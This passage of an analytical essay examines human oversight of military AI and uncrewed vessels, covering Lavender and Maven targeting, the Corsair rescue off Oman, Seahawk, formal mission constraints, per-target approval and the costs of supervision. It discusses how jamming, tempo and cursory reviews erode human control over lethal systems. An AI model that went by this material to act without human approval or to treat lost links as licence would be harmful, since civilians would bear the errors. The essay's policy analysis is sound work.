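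By the officers' account, their superiors decided that a brief review of each name was enough. *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, makes the haste sound like a property of the software. He writes that Lavender reportedly identified targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide. But Lavender did not fire anything, and Abraham's sources said the army often attacked people at home at night, when most would presumably still have been there an hour later. A hundred analysts spending an hour on each name could have reviewed the whole list in about nine weeks.

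The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army said it assesses proportionality separately for each strike. If the officers are right, even a perfect review would have approved many of the same strikes, because the expected deaths were within the limit.

### Iran

Maven, the American military's main targeting software, combines intelligence from many sources. CSIS reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, or formal acquisition program, in March 2026. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it another ten times faster. He says this made it possible to plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. He gives no source for these figures, and he is arguing that AI will run future wars, so they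 need confirmation from official records or independent reporting.

If the total is right, there were about 342 strikes a day, or one every four minutes. Many people can review targets at once, so each target could have had more than four minutes of review. Reviewing every target for an hour would take 43 people working eight-hour shifts, while reviewing each for 20 seconds would take one person less than two hours a day. The number of strikes is therefore not enough to work out how long each review took.

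The total is also ambiguous. A headquarters might count ten bombs on one airfield as one strike or as ten. The total doesn't separate targets that planners may have studied for years before the war, such as a radar station, from those they may have had only minutes to consider, such as a mobile missile launcher. It leaves out every target that reviewers rejected, although rejections would be a good sign that reviewers were reading the files.

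The claim about speed is slightly more informative. Together, the two increases would make targeting 50 times as fast. If Lacey means the time from finding a target to approving it, the process now takes 2% as long as before, so any human review that used to take more than 2% of that time must have become shorter. For example, if a target used to take 50 hours, including two hours of legal and command review, the whole process, including review, must now fit within one hour. If he means the number of targets a headquarters can process in a day, each review could take as long as before, provided the number of reviewers also grew.

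Several records would show what the reviews involved:

- when each reviewer opened a target's file, and when they approved or rejected it;
- what evidence they examined apart from the software's summary;
- how many targets each person reviewed in a shift, and how many they rejected;
- when somebody last checked for civilians before the attack;
- what investigators later found at the site.

Records of how often reviewers reject proposals would be most useful alongside records of how many approved targets turned out to be wrong. A reviewer who rejects only one proposal in a hundred may be careless, or the software may be very good. If investigators later find that a tenth of the approved targets were wrong, it is more likely that the reviewer was careless or lacked information.

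Inquiries into civilian deaths can uncover such details, as one did after an American strike in Kabul in August 2021. Drones had followed a white car for about eight hours because analysts thought its driver was planning an attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, but blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss.

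People controlled the drones, chose the target and had hours to think about it, yet they misunderstood what they were seeing. Investigators who checked only whether a human had approved the strike would have missed this mistake. For a strike planned with Maven, they would also need to find out what the software displayed and which version was running.

### The rescue off Oman

Unarmed work is usually easier to supervise. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon confirmed in March 2026 that it was using uncrewed speedboats for patrols in its operations against Iran, the first time it had acknowledged using such vessels in an active conflict. Sampson (2026) reports in *US soldiers rescued by drone after Apache helicopter goes down* that Task Force 59 began fielding the Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by the American firm Saronic, in the region late that month.

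On 8 June, an Army Apache helicopter with two people aboard went down near Oman. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while the military said it was still investigating. WHEE's *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter shot down*, an ABC News report, cites an official who said a Corsair drone boat located the crew, who then climbed aboard. The boat took them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. The rescue took about two hours. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that, according to a military spokesman, the boat was chosen for its proximity and capability.

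It is unclear how much the boat did by itself. Space War's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*, an AFP report, says an operator piloted it remotely. gCaptain's *Billion-Dollar USV Builder Saronic Scores Operational Milestone in Oman Rescue* notes that a Corsair can work under remote supervision or autonomously, and that few details of the operation are public. "Located" could mean that software detected two people in the water, that the operator saw them on camera, or that someone sent the boat to an emergency beacon's signal.

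If AFP is right, the operator had live control and could stop the boat as long as the link held. The aircrew could also see the boat and decide whether to board it, a choice that people under attack don't have. Accountability was fairly clear too, because the military publicly named the unit responsible the next day.

It is harder to judge whether the operators understood the boat well enough. The Hudson Institute's Bryan Clark told AFP that the drone's role was a surprise, because these boats do surveillance and aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue. An operator bringing one alongside people in the water at about three in the morning has to know how it handles at low speed and where its cameras have blind spots. Saronic had tested eight Corsairs together more than 70 nautical miles offshore, but those tests would have taught operators little about picking up survivors. According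 to gCaptain, they covered harbour transits, patrols, loitering and operations without communications.

The rescue took few people and little equipment. By comparison, CSIS reports that recovering the two-person crew of an F-15E shot down over Iran in April involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, though finding airmen in hostile territory is a much harder job. The smaller rescue is weaker evidence about supervising autonomy, because a person was apparently steering.

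It also provides little evidence about armed boats, even though some of the work is similar. The Jerusalem Post reports that uncrewed speedboats like those on patrol can be used for surveillance or kamikaze strikes. In both a rescue and a kamikaze strike, an operator may have to find something small in a camera image and steer the boat to it. But mistaking a floating crate for a survivor delays a rescue by only a few minutes, whereas an operator who mistakes fishermen for raiders and strikes them with an explosive boat kills them.

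Mine clearance is somewhere between these cases. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao says that underwater drones have removed mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and that this would have been impossible in a contested area without them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*. The drones help to destroy weapons, but a mine is a military object regardless of what people nearby are doing. The operator mainly needs to know whether the object is a mine and whether anyone is close to it.

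### An uncrewed vessel with a carrier group

On 14 October 2026, Cao announced that the USS Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had become the first to deploy with a large uncrewed surface vessel. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, but The Maritime Executive gives the date as 8 October.

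The Bloomberg report identifies the vessel as Seahawk, citing a person familiar with the ship. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* says the Navy had not disclosed the vessel or its payload. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* says the manufacturer, Leidos, had announced on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group. Both reported departure dates are later than that, so Leidos may have been describing the preparations.

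In August 2025, the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) still described Seahawk as a prototype for research and experimentation. OKDIARIO reports that the Navy transferred it to the operational fleet the following April. The experiments were partly meant to show how best to use such vessels and integrate them into the fleet. Deployment is a sensible way to keep learning, but the sailors who supervise Seahawk now also have other ships to protect.

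Those sailors may have had little practice with it. The Bloomberg report, citing Leidos, says personnel from the Roosevelt operated Seahawk during the summer's Rim of the Pacific exercises near Hawaii. However, ExecutiveBiz, also relying on Leidos, reports that Seahawk's sister ship Sea Hunter was the only medium uncrewed vessel there. The two vessels use the same autonomy software, but Leidos redesigned Seahawk's other systems to need less human attention. If the crew practised only with Sea Hunter, they still had to learn about any faults particular to Seahawk.

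People can monitor Seahawk and intervene remotely, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Seahawk*. Backup links help if one link fails, but carrier groups sometimes stop transmitting altogether to avoid detection. The supervisor might then have to choose between correcting the vessel's course and keeping the carrier hidden. Shephard's title raises the related question of who takes command if the ship controlling the uncrewed systems is lost. Another crew could take over only if it had a working link, the right equipment and current information on what the vessel was doing.

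As far as is publicly known, Seahawk is unarmed. The Maritime Executive reports that it was built mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, and that the Navy has not released details of its current equipment. Cao called the vessel a force multiplier and told his audience, "Imagine having more guns out there," but his remark is better evidence of what the Navy wants than of what Seahawk carries.

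Another vessel, a Saildrone Surveyor, launched two missiles alongside the same carrier group during this summer's exercises, through a Navy control system called the Adjunct Remote Engagement System, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026). The system's name suggests that a person elsewhere gives the order to fire, but the article doesn't explain who chose the target or what they could see. Saildrone and Lockheed Martin, which makes the missiles, began the project in October 2025 and had it working within six months.

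The Surveyor also worked with a helicopter to detect, classify and identify a mock threat. A vessel that can help identify a threat and launch a missile has most of what an autonomous weapon needs. Whether it becomes one depends largely on whether the software has to wait for a person before launching.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five tests to each case. It relies on the officers' disputed account of Lavender and assumes that the reports about the V2U's autonomy are correct.

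| Case | Information | Understanding | Time | Power to intervene | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack after losing its link | Live until the link fails | Depends on experience with the tracking software | Before the pilot marks the target | None in the last seconds | Pilot and commander |
| V2U | Only what people knew before contact ended | Unknown | Before launch | None once out of contact | Commander, in principle |
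| Lavender | Little beyond the target's sex | Knew the rough error rate, but not which names were wrong | About 20 seconds | Could reject a target | Commanders who set the rules |
| Maven in Iran | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the approval procedure | Commanders |
| Corsair rescue | Live, if AFP is right | Possibly little practice at rescue | About two hours in all | Remote control while the link held | Task Force 59 |
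| Seahawk with the carrier | Live while linked | Crew's practice unclear | Usually minutes when navigating | Remote, with backup links | Strike group's commander |

The V2U has the most autonomy, but human oversight also failed badly with Lavender, even though a person had to approve each target. A system's level of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how well people oversee it.

Imagining people in the machine's place, with the same orders and the same time, helps show whether autonomy is to blame for lost oversight. If a pilot with a working link replaced the V2U's software, he could hold fire when he saw a school bus. The lost oversight there comes from autonomy, though jamming may be the reason for using it. If a hundred clerks had compiled Lavender's list by hand, a 20-second review would have been just as poor. That failure comes mostly from orders and tempo, although the clerks would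 have needed much longer to produce so many names.

Commanders can do enormous harm with weapons that have very little autonomy. CSIS reports that Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Shaheds mostly fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. If an officer chose the apartment building that a drone hits, that officer had enough control to be responsible, and better oversight of the drone's software would not have saved the residents.

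Permissive rules of engagement also need to be addressed separately. More time helps a reviewer find a mistake, and a better link helps a pilot call off an attack, but neither prevents expected civilian deaths that the rules allow. An army could pass all five tests and still violate the laws of war, because the tests measure only whether people controlled an attack.

In Small Wars Journal, Lacey argues that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose to one that doesn't, because future AI systems will fight faster than people can think. This is plausible for some defences, such as guns that stop incoming missiles, but much less convincing for the campaign in Iran, where his own figure works out at one strike every four minutes. He could reply that Iran lacked comparable AI and that a war between equally advanced forces would move faster. That may be true, but many targets,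 such as bridges and fuel depots, would still be there after a careful review.

He would instead have officers write the commander's intent in advance, probably over tens of thousands of pages, and leave the AI to follow it. He concedes that officers would have to specify moral limits that earlier plans left to a commander's conscience. Nobody could keep a document that long in mind, so a commander might sign orders without understanding what the machines would do in a given case.

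### Can machines improve human judgement?

The case for these systems is that people make better decisions when software does the searching and sorting. Clark gives an example in Stars and Stripes (2026). China's maritime militia uses ships that look like fishing boats on radar but gather intelligence and might interfere with a carrier's operations. An uncrewed vessel with cameras can stay near such a ship and show the commander what radar can't, which would help the commander tell militia ships from real fishing boats.

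Ukraine's Delta software also gives people more ways to notice a mistake. CSIS reports that it combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports from civilians, and helps users tell friend from foe. A commander with this information is less likely to be as isolated as the Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003. The information can still be wrong, and CSIS provides no error rates.

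Whether the time saved gives analysts longer for each decision depends on how many decisions the commander then expects. Suppose an analyst spends six hours of an eight-hour shift gathering information on ten targets, which leaves two hours to judge them, or 12 minutes each. If software cuts the gathering to one hour regardless of the number of targets, she can spend 42 minutes on each of the ten. If her commander asks for 35 targets, she is back to 12 minutes each, and if he asks for 500, she has about 50 seconds each.

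Navies face the same temptation. The defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that the US Navy wants uncrewed systems partly because its fleet is shrinking, can't meet current demand and is operating at a very high tempo. If an uncrewed vessel takes over a patrol, its human supervisors could use the time saved to study suspicious contacts more carefully, but a navy short of ships is more likely to give them another vessel to watch.

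## What could keep oversight meaningful as numbers grow?

If supervisors keep getting more vessels to watch, any useful remedy must work with less time for each one. One option is to make more of the judgments before launch, when nobody is in a hurry. A commander can limit where a weapon may act, for how long, against what types of target and how many times. Meaningful human command depends on such limits, but it is hard to write them in a form that a commander can read and a machine can follow exactly.

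### From a mission order to a set of constraints

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method for this called the Mission Execution Ontology. The Naval Postgraduate School in California developed it with the missile maker Raytheon, which paid for the project. An ontology here is a formal vocabulary that defines things such as missions, goals, vehicles and constraints, and how they can relate to one another.

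Planners first divide a mission into phases, such as launch, search, track and return. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, meaning the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. Planners specify what happens after each outcome. After a failure the vehicle might try to recover, and after an exception it might hold its position and wait for instructions.

This keeps the logic small enough to check. The project's example mission, rescuing a sailor who has fallen overboard, has eight phases, which gives 24 arrows on a diagram. If the vehicle enters each phase no more than once, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can check them all. Researchers at the school had already checked every outcome for Aries, an underwater vehicle of the early 2000s. They had learned from an earlier vehicle that nobody can, in general, prove a mission correct if the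 software controlling it imitates human reasoning.

The planners then write the rules of engagement into the order as constraints: safe zones, time limits on delegated authority, and permissions that the vehicle must have before it starts a phase. Software translates the order into short three-part statements, such as "attack phase / requires / commander's permission", and a checking program looks for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Finally, the planners run the mission in a simulator, revise the order, and repeat the checks.

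A mission that repeats a step, such as a search, also needs a rule for when to stop. Brutzman and colleagues list several, including a maximum number of repeats, a deadline, low power and a danger to friendly forces, but leave writing them all as formal constraints to future work. A limit on the number of attacks could work like the maximum number of repeats, but a limit of one attack per boat would still allow 1,000 boats to make 1,000 attacks. A commander who wanted at most ten attacks from the fleet would need to arm only ten boats or have the boats share a count by radio.

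### The hospital ship

In the hardest of the project's four naval scenarios, armed uncrewed systems are guarding the edge of a naval task force when an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. In one version, the systems react to the signals at once and attack the ship, which is a war crime.

In the other version, the order includes a phase in which the systems compare the signals with other evidence and classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A human must then confirm the classification and permit the use of lethal force. Since no human has given permission, the systems don't attack. They report the threat and start looking for whoever is behind it.

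The two safeguards fail in different ways. Classification depends on sensors and software. A logical check can confirm that the order contains a classification phase, but not that the software will recognise a hospital ship at night. Human permission depends on a working communications link, unless the commander gives permission before launch, which the method allows. In that case, only the classifier protects the hospital ship, and the order could still pass every logical check.

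Brutzman and colleagues conclude that well-defined orders and secure messages can maintain human control at long range, even when an enemy uses jamming and deception. Most of their evidence comes from simulation, which includes only the deceptions its designers thought of. Aries and its predecessor went to sea, but their software had no ethical constraints. An undated project flyer, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, describes field experiments as still to come.

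The method helps most with understanding, because a commander can read a diagram with 24 arrows but not the tens of thousands of pages of written intent that Lacey proposes. It also helps with accountability, because a digital signature shows who issued each order. It gives her time to decide by having her do so before the launch, but it can't supply facts that emerge afterwards.

It also scales fairly well, because 1,000 boats with the same order need only one logical check. The commander still has to predict what the boats might encounter, which gets harder as missions get longer. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Clark (2023) recommended making missions shorter or simpler to fit the autonomy that already exists. For example, the Air Force could use an uncrewed aircraft to jam radars instead of expecting it to evade defences and deliver weapons.

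### One approval, one target

Another approach is to have a person authorise each target. In 2026, the British arms company BAE Systems tested this with its Nautomate control system on a 14-metre patrol boat. Naval Today reports that in one run, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. In another, it carried a remotely operated gun mount called Seahawk. An operator identified a target as a threat and authorised the attack. The software then controlled the gun, which could fire only at that target.

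BAE says the system scored direct hits from about a kilometre away. A highly trained former Royal Marine operating the gun manually had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. BAE also says the system used less ammunition and stayed accurate at speed in difficult seas.

In BAE's earlier boat trials, which finished in early 2019, the weapon stayed "firmly under a human operator's control", according to Naval News' *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS*. The newer arrangement leaves the decision to a person and the shooting to software. This division is sensible because choosing a target requires judgement, while a gun's accuracy is easy to measure. Restricting the gun to one target also reduces the danger of it switching to something nearby, provided the software can detect when it has lost the target.

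These are the company's own results, though, and the published account doesn't give the number of shots or hits. It also mentions no harmless boats near the target, so the operator may not have faced a difficult choice. The trial is therefore evidence that the software shoots well, but little evidence of how well people approve targets. The longer range could make approval harder. At a kilometre, a boat looks half as long on the same camera as it does at 500 metres, so the gun may hit a boat before the operator can see whether it is carrying nets.

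When requests arrive faster than an operator can judge them, she may approve some without looking, and she then has no meaningful control over those attacks. The safer rule is for a request to lapse if she doesn't answer it. Approvals should also expire, because a boat's crew may turn away or surrender after she approves the attack. The time limits in Brutzman and colleagues' method could enforce both rules.

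A navy could also test whether operators are still judging the requests by including some targets it knows to be harmless during exercises, much as airport scanners show security staff fake images of weapons. But if an operator rejects 20 harmless targets in a row, her supervisors can be 95% confident only that she would approve fewer than about one in seven. They would need hundreds of tests to show that she rarely makes this mistake.

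If the operator has a clear picture and enough time, individual approval can meet the tests of information, time, power to intervene and accountability, but it doesn't teach her how the software fails. A navy also needs to know whether anyone can switch the approval step off. BAE Systems' brochure *Nautomate® Intelligent autonomous control system* advertises a range from direct remote control to "completely autonomous". That range applies to the vessel, not the gun, but a buyer should ask about both.

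### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that armed forces could learn from the way soldiers work with dogs. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning, and the dog sometimes does the wrong thing, but the handler copes because he knows the dog well and can sense when conditions may make it misbehave. Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI should be handlers rather than users, and that familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each decision.

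Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system. They would study the training data and the system's mistakes, and try to make it fail. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to let the system act, and would have to stop an attack if they thought it too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. Wood argues that this would make clear who is responsible for what the system does.

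The proposal does best on the tests of understanding and accountability, and gives handlers a clear power to refuse. Wood calls it a sketch and reports no trials. One problem is that familiarity can increase trust without improving predictions. Wood notes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but do not always predict the animals' behavior as well.

A classifier may also give fewer warnings than a dog. A nervous dog shows it in its ears and posture, but software can mistake a fishing boat for a raider and still report a high confidence score. A handler would have to learn other signs of likely error, such as glare on the water or a type of hull the system has misidentified before, and he can learn them only if somebody tells him when the system was wrong.

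Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a 2009 news report about a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. A navy that buys cheap boats so it can afford to lose them doesn't want its sailors to risk their lives for one. Wood therefore suggests pairing a handler with an AI program that engineers can load into different vehicles, so the handler keeps the partner even if the vehicle sinks.

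Assigning each boat its own handler, as with military dogs, could not work for a large fleet. A dog rests when its handler does, but a boat at sea needs supervision day and night, which takes about five people working in shifts. A fleet of 1,000 boats would need 5,000 handlers, compared with 250 operators if each person on watch supervised 20 boats.

Pairing people with programs is more realistic than pairing them with individual machines. If all 1,000 boats run the same program, all 250 operators can get to know it and share what they learn. But each operator's relationship with the program is much weaker than it would be with a single machine. Operators can't each decide how engineers retrain a program that everyone uses, and if it changes every quarter, they in effect have to get to know a new one four times a year. An operator can also know the program well without knowing that one of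 her boats has salt on its camera.

Wood warns that an error in networked AI can spread to many machines, and concludes that these systems need closer ties to their handlers than dogs do. Fielding them in large numbers loosens those ties. A navy could compromise by appointing perhaps 20 specialist handlers for each program. They would take part in the system's training, try to break each new version, and teach the 250 operators what had changed. This would preserve much of the knowledge, but the operator on watch would rely on other people's familiarity with the system. It would be unfair to blame her for a failure that only the specialists could have foreseen.

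### Controls on growth

A navy could also slow the growth of its fleet or make that growth easier to manage, most simply by buying fewer types of boat. The imaginary navy with 20 types in three seas had 240 combinations of type, environment and update to check each year. With three types, it would have 36.

Common software also helps, though engineers still have to test it on each hull. Brutzman and colleagues want the US Navy to include their constraints in its shared autonomy architecture and control system, so commanders could write similar orders for different vessels. BAE already uses Nautomate's software architecture in both boats and an underwater vehicle. BAE says the system was ready for the patrol boat demonstration within a few days, which shows that installation can be quick but not how much testing each new boat needs.

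Staged release is more important when boats share software, because a fault can spread to all of them. A navy could send an update to ten boats first, then 100, then all 1,000. At the Pacific deployment's rate, ten boats would have about 20 encounters in a week. If nothing went wrong, testers could be 95% confident only that the fault rate was below about 14%. A fault-free week with 100 boats would lower that limit to about 1.5%. The early stages would probably reveal an update that stopped boats from restarting, but could easily miss one that occasionally misread a fishing boat. A fault that depends on jamming would not appear unless somebody jammed the first boats on purpose.

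Two weeks of staged release may also be too slow in a war. *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from a Munich research institute (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), points out that armed forces buy hardware over decades but need to change its software within days or hours. It proposes incremental certification, which would presumably let testers concentrate on what an update had changed. It lists a demonstration as a goal for 2027 to 2029, so a navy buying boats now cannot count on this method.

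To make sure operators retrain after an update, a navy could program its control stations to connect them only to boats running software versions they have trained on. But in a crisis, a boat might need help when nobody on duty is qualified for its version. Making updates compatible with what operators already know would reduce retraining.

A cap on the number of machines per operator protects the operator's time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small civilian drones set a cap of one per pilot, unless the agency grants a waiver. A cap that low would remove much of the benefit of boats that steer themselves, but it would be reasonable for their guns. One person could supervise 50 boats searching a bay, while software unlocked the guns on only one boat for each person free to judge targets. Fan-out calculations would then apply only to the boats' movement.

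Finally, fielding could depend on test results. A navy might go from ten boats to 100 only after independent testers had found that serious interventions were rare enough. Brutzman and colleagues propose a similar scale for missions, on which a system would have to qualify for each level:

1. rescues close to the human commander;
2. rescues at long distance;
3. long missions in which the system may use lethal force;
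4. missions against an enemy who tries to deceive it.

Such a rule works only if the testers can refuse. Refusing is difficult once a navy has paid for the boats, and harder if the testing office has lost half its staff.

Some of these controls already exist in part. The table covers published rules and practice, but individual units may have stricter rules.

| Control | Test it mainly serves | Where something like it is in force |
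|---|---|---|
| Fewer types and common software | Understanding | Partly in the US Navy, which is putting 47 robotics programmes under one office but also seeking more vessel designs |
| Staged release | None directly, but it limits how far a fault spreads | Common in civilian software |
| Retraining after changes | Understanding | Partly in US policy, which requires new tests after changes and adequate training |
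| Cap on machines per operator | Time | The US rules for small civilian drones; the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 sets no number |
| Fielding that depends on tests | Understanding and accountability | US senior reviews of autonomous weapons, with exemptions; sea demonstrations before companies can win contracts for the Navy's medium vessels |

### Would less human involvement work better?

Clark argued in his testimony that automation and direct communication between machines have reduced the need for people to act as intermediaries. In most missions, he said, "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve it". He cited no study for this claim.

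Some evidence supports Clark. BAE's software apparently outshot a trained marine, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, aircraft that needed help waited more than four minutes on average for operators to notice. Clark also argues that China studies how American forces work together and looks for weak points, including the networks that connect them. Uncrewed systems that only follow crewed ships and aircraft are as predictable as the crews, so he wants them to act more independently.

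But Clark's own model of good automation keeps people in an important role. He describes a warehouse where simple robots move shelves while people recognise objects and pick them up, which is easy for people and hard for robots. A navy could similarly let boats steer, search and aim while people decide what the boats have found. Clark's claim is most convincing for missile defence and for tasks that machines already do better than people.

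Whether an operator lowers performance also depends on how a navy measures it. Suppose there are 20 raiders among a fishing fleet. Software acting alone stops 19 of them and fires on five fishing boats. With an operator reviewing each target, the system stops 15 raiders and fires on one fishing boat. Review reduces the number of raiders stopped by about a fifth. But if letting a raider through counts as 1 and firing on a harmless boat counts as 20, the software's errors total 101 and the reviewed system's total 25. Wood makes a similar point about trust: a system may be less reliable at striking because its designers built in more restraint.

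Oversight also protects more than performance. Even if software made fewer mistakes than any operator, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to impose on fishermen and answer for the results. Better performance alone therefore can't justify removing people from the decision altogether. A commander could make that decision before the mission, so the argument doesn't require a person at every step.

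Brutzman and colleagues go further and say that ethical control makes forces more effective. This is true in the hospital ship scenario because the researchers designed it to make a fast response wrong. If the signals had come from a real warship, the task force might have lost a ship while waiting for a human to confirm the target.

### The costs

Human approval takes time, and the delays add up when several targets appear at once. A raider travelling at 60 knots covers about 930 metres in 30 seconds. If the operator first sees it two kilometres away and takes 30 seconds to approve the attack, it will still be just over a kilometre away, close to the range at which BAE says its gun can hit. If she then takes another 30 seconds to judge a second raider beside the first, that raider will be only about 150 metres away.

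Oversight also costs money. If a navy lowered its cap from 20 boats per operator to ten, its 1,000 boats would need 500 operators instead of 250. Assuming each operator costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess, the extra staff would cost $37.5 million a year, or $37,500 per boat. That is 15% of the purchase price of a $250,000 boat like Ukraine's, every year, but only about 0.1% for one of the US Navy's $40 million vessels. Oversight is therefore a much bigger expense, relative to price, for the cheap machines that armed forces want to buy in the largest numbers. Clark lists savings on training among the reasons to buy uncrewed systems, and retraining operators after each update would use up some of those savings.

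More money may not solve the problem of jamming. Approving individual targets, recalling a boat, sharing a count of attacks and sending an urgent fix all require a link. Brutzman and colleagues suggest compressing messages so they can use weak links, and signing them digitally so an enemy can't forge them. Neither helps if the enemy blocks the link completely. They also warn that missing even one message, such as a permission, can invalidate the actions that follow it.

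A navy therefore has to decide in advance what its boats will do without a link. By jamming the link, an enemy can disarm boats that are set to hold fire, or end human control over boats that are set to choose targets themselves. In open sea, the navy could let guns that stop missiles keep firing. Near a coast with fishing boats, holding fire is the better choice, even though the navy's boats cannot stop a raider until the jamming ends.
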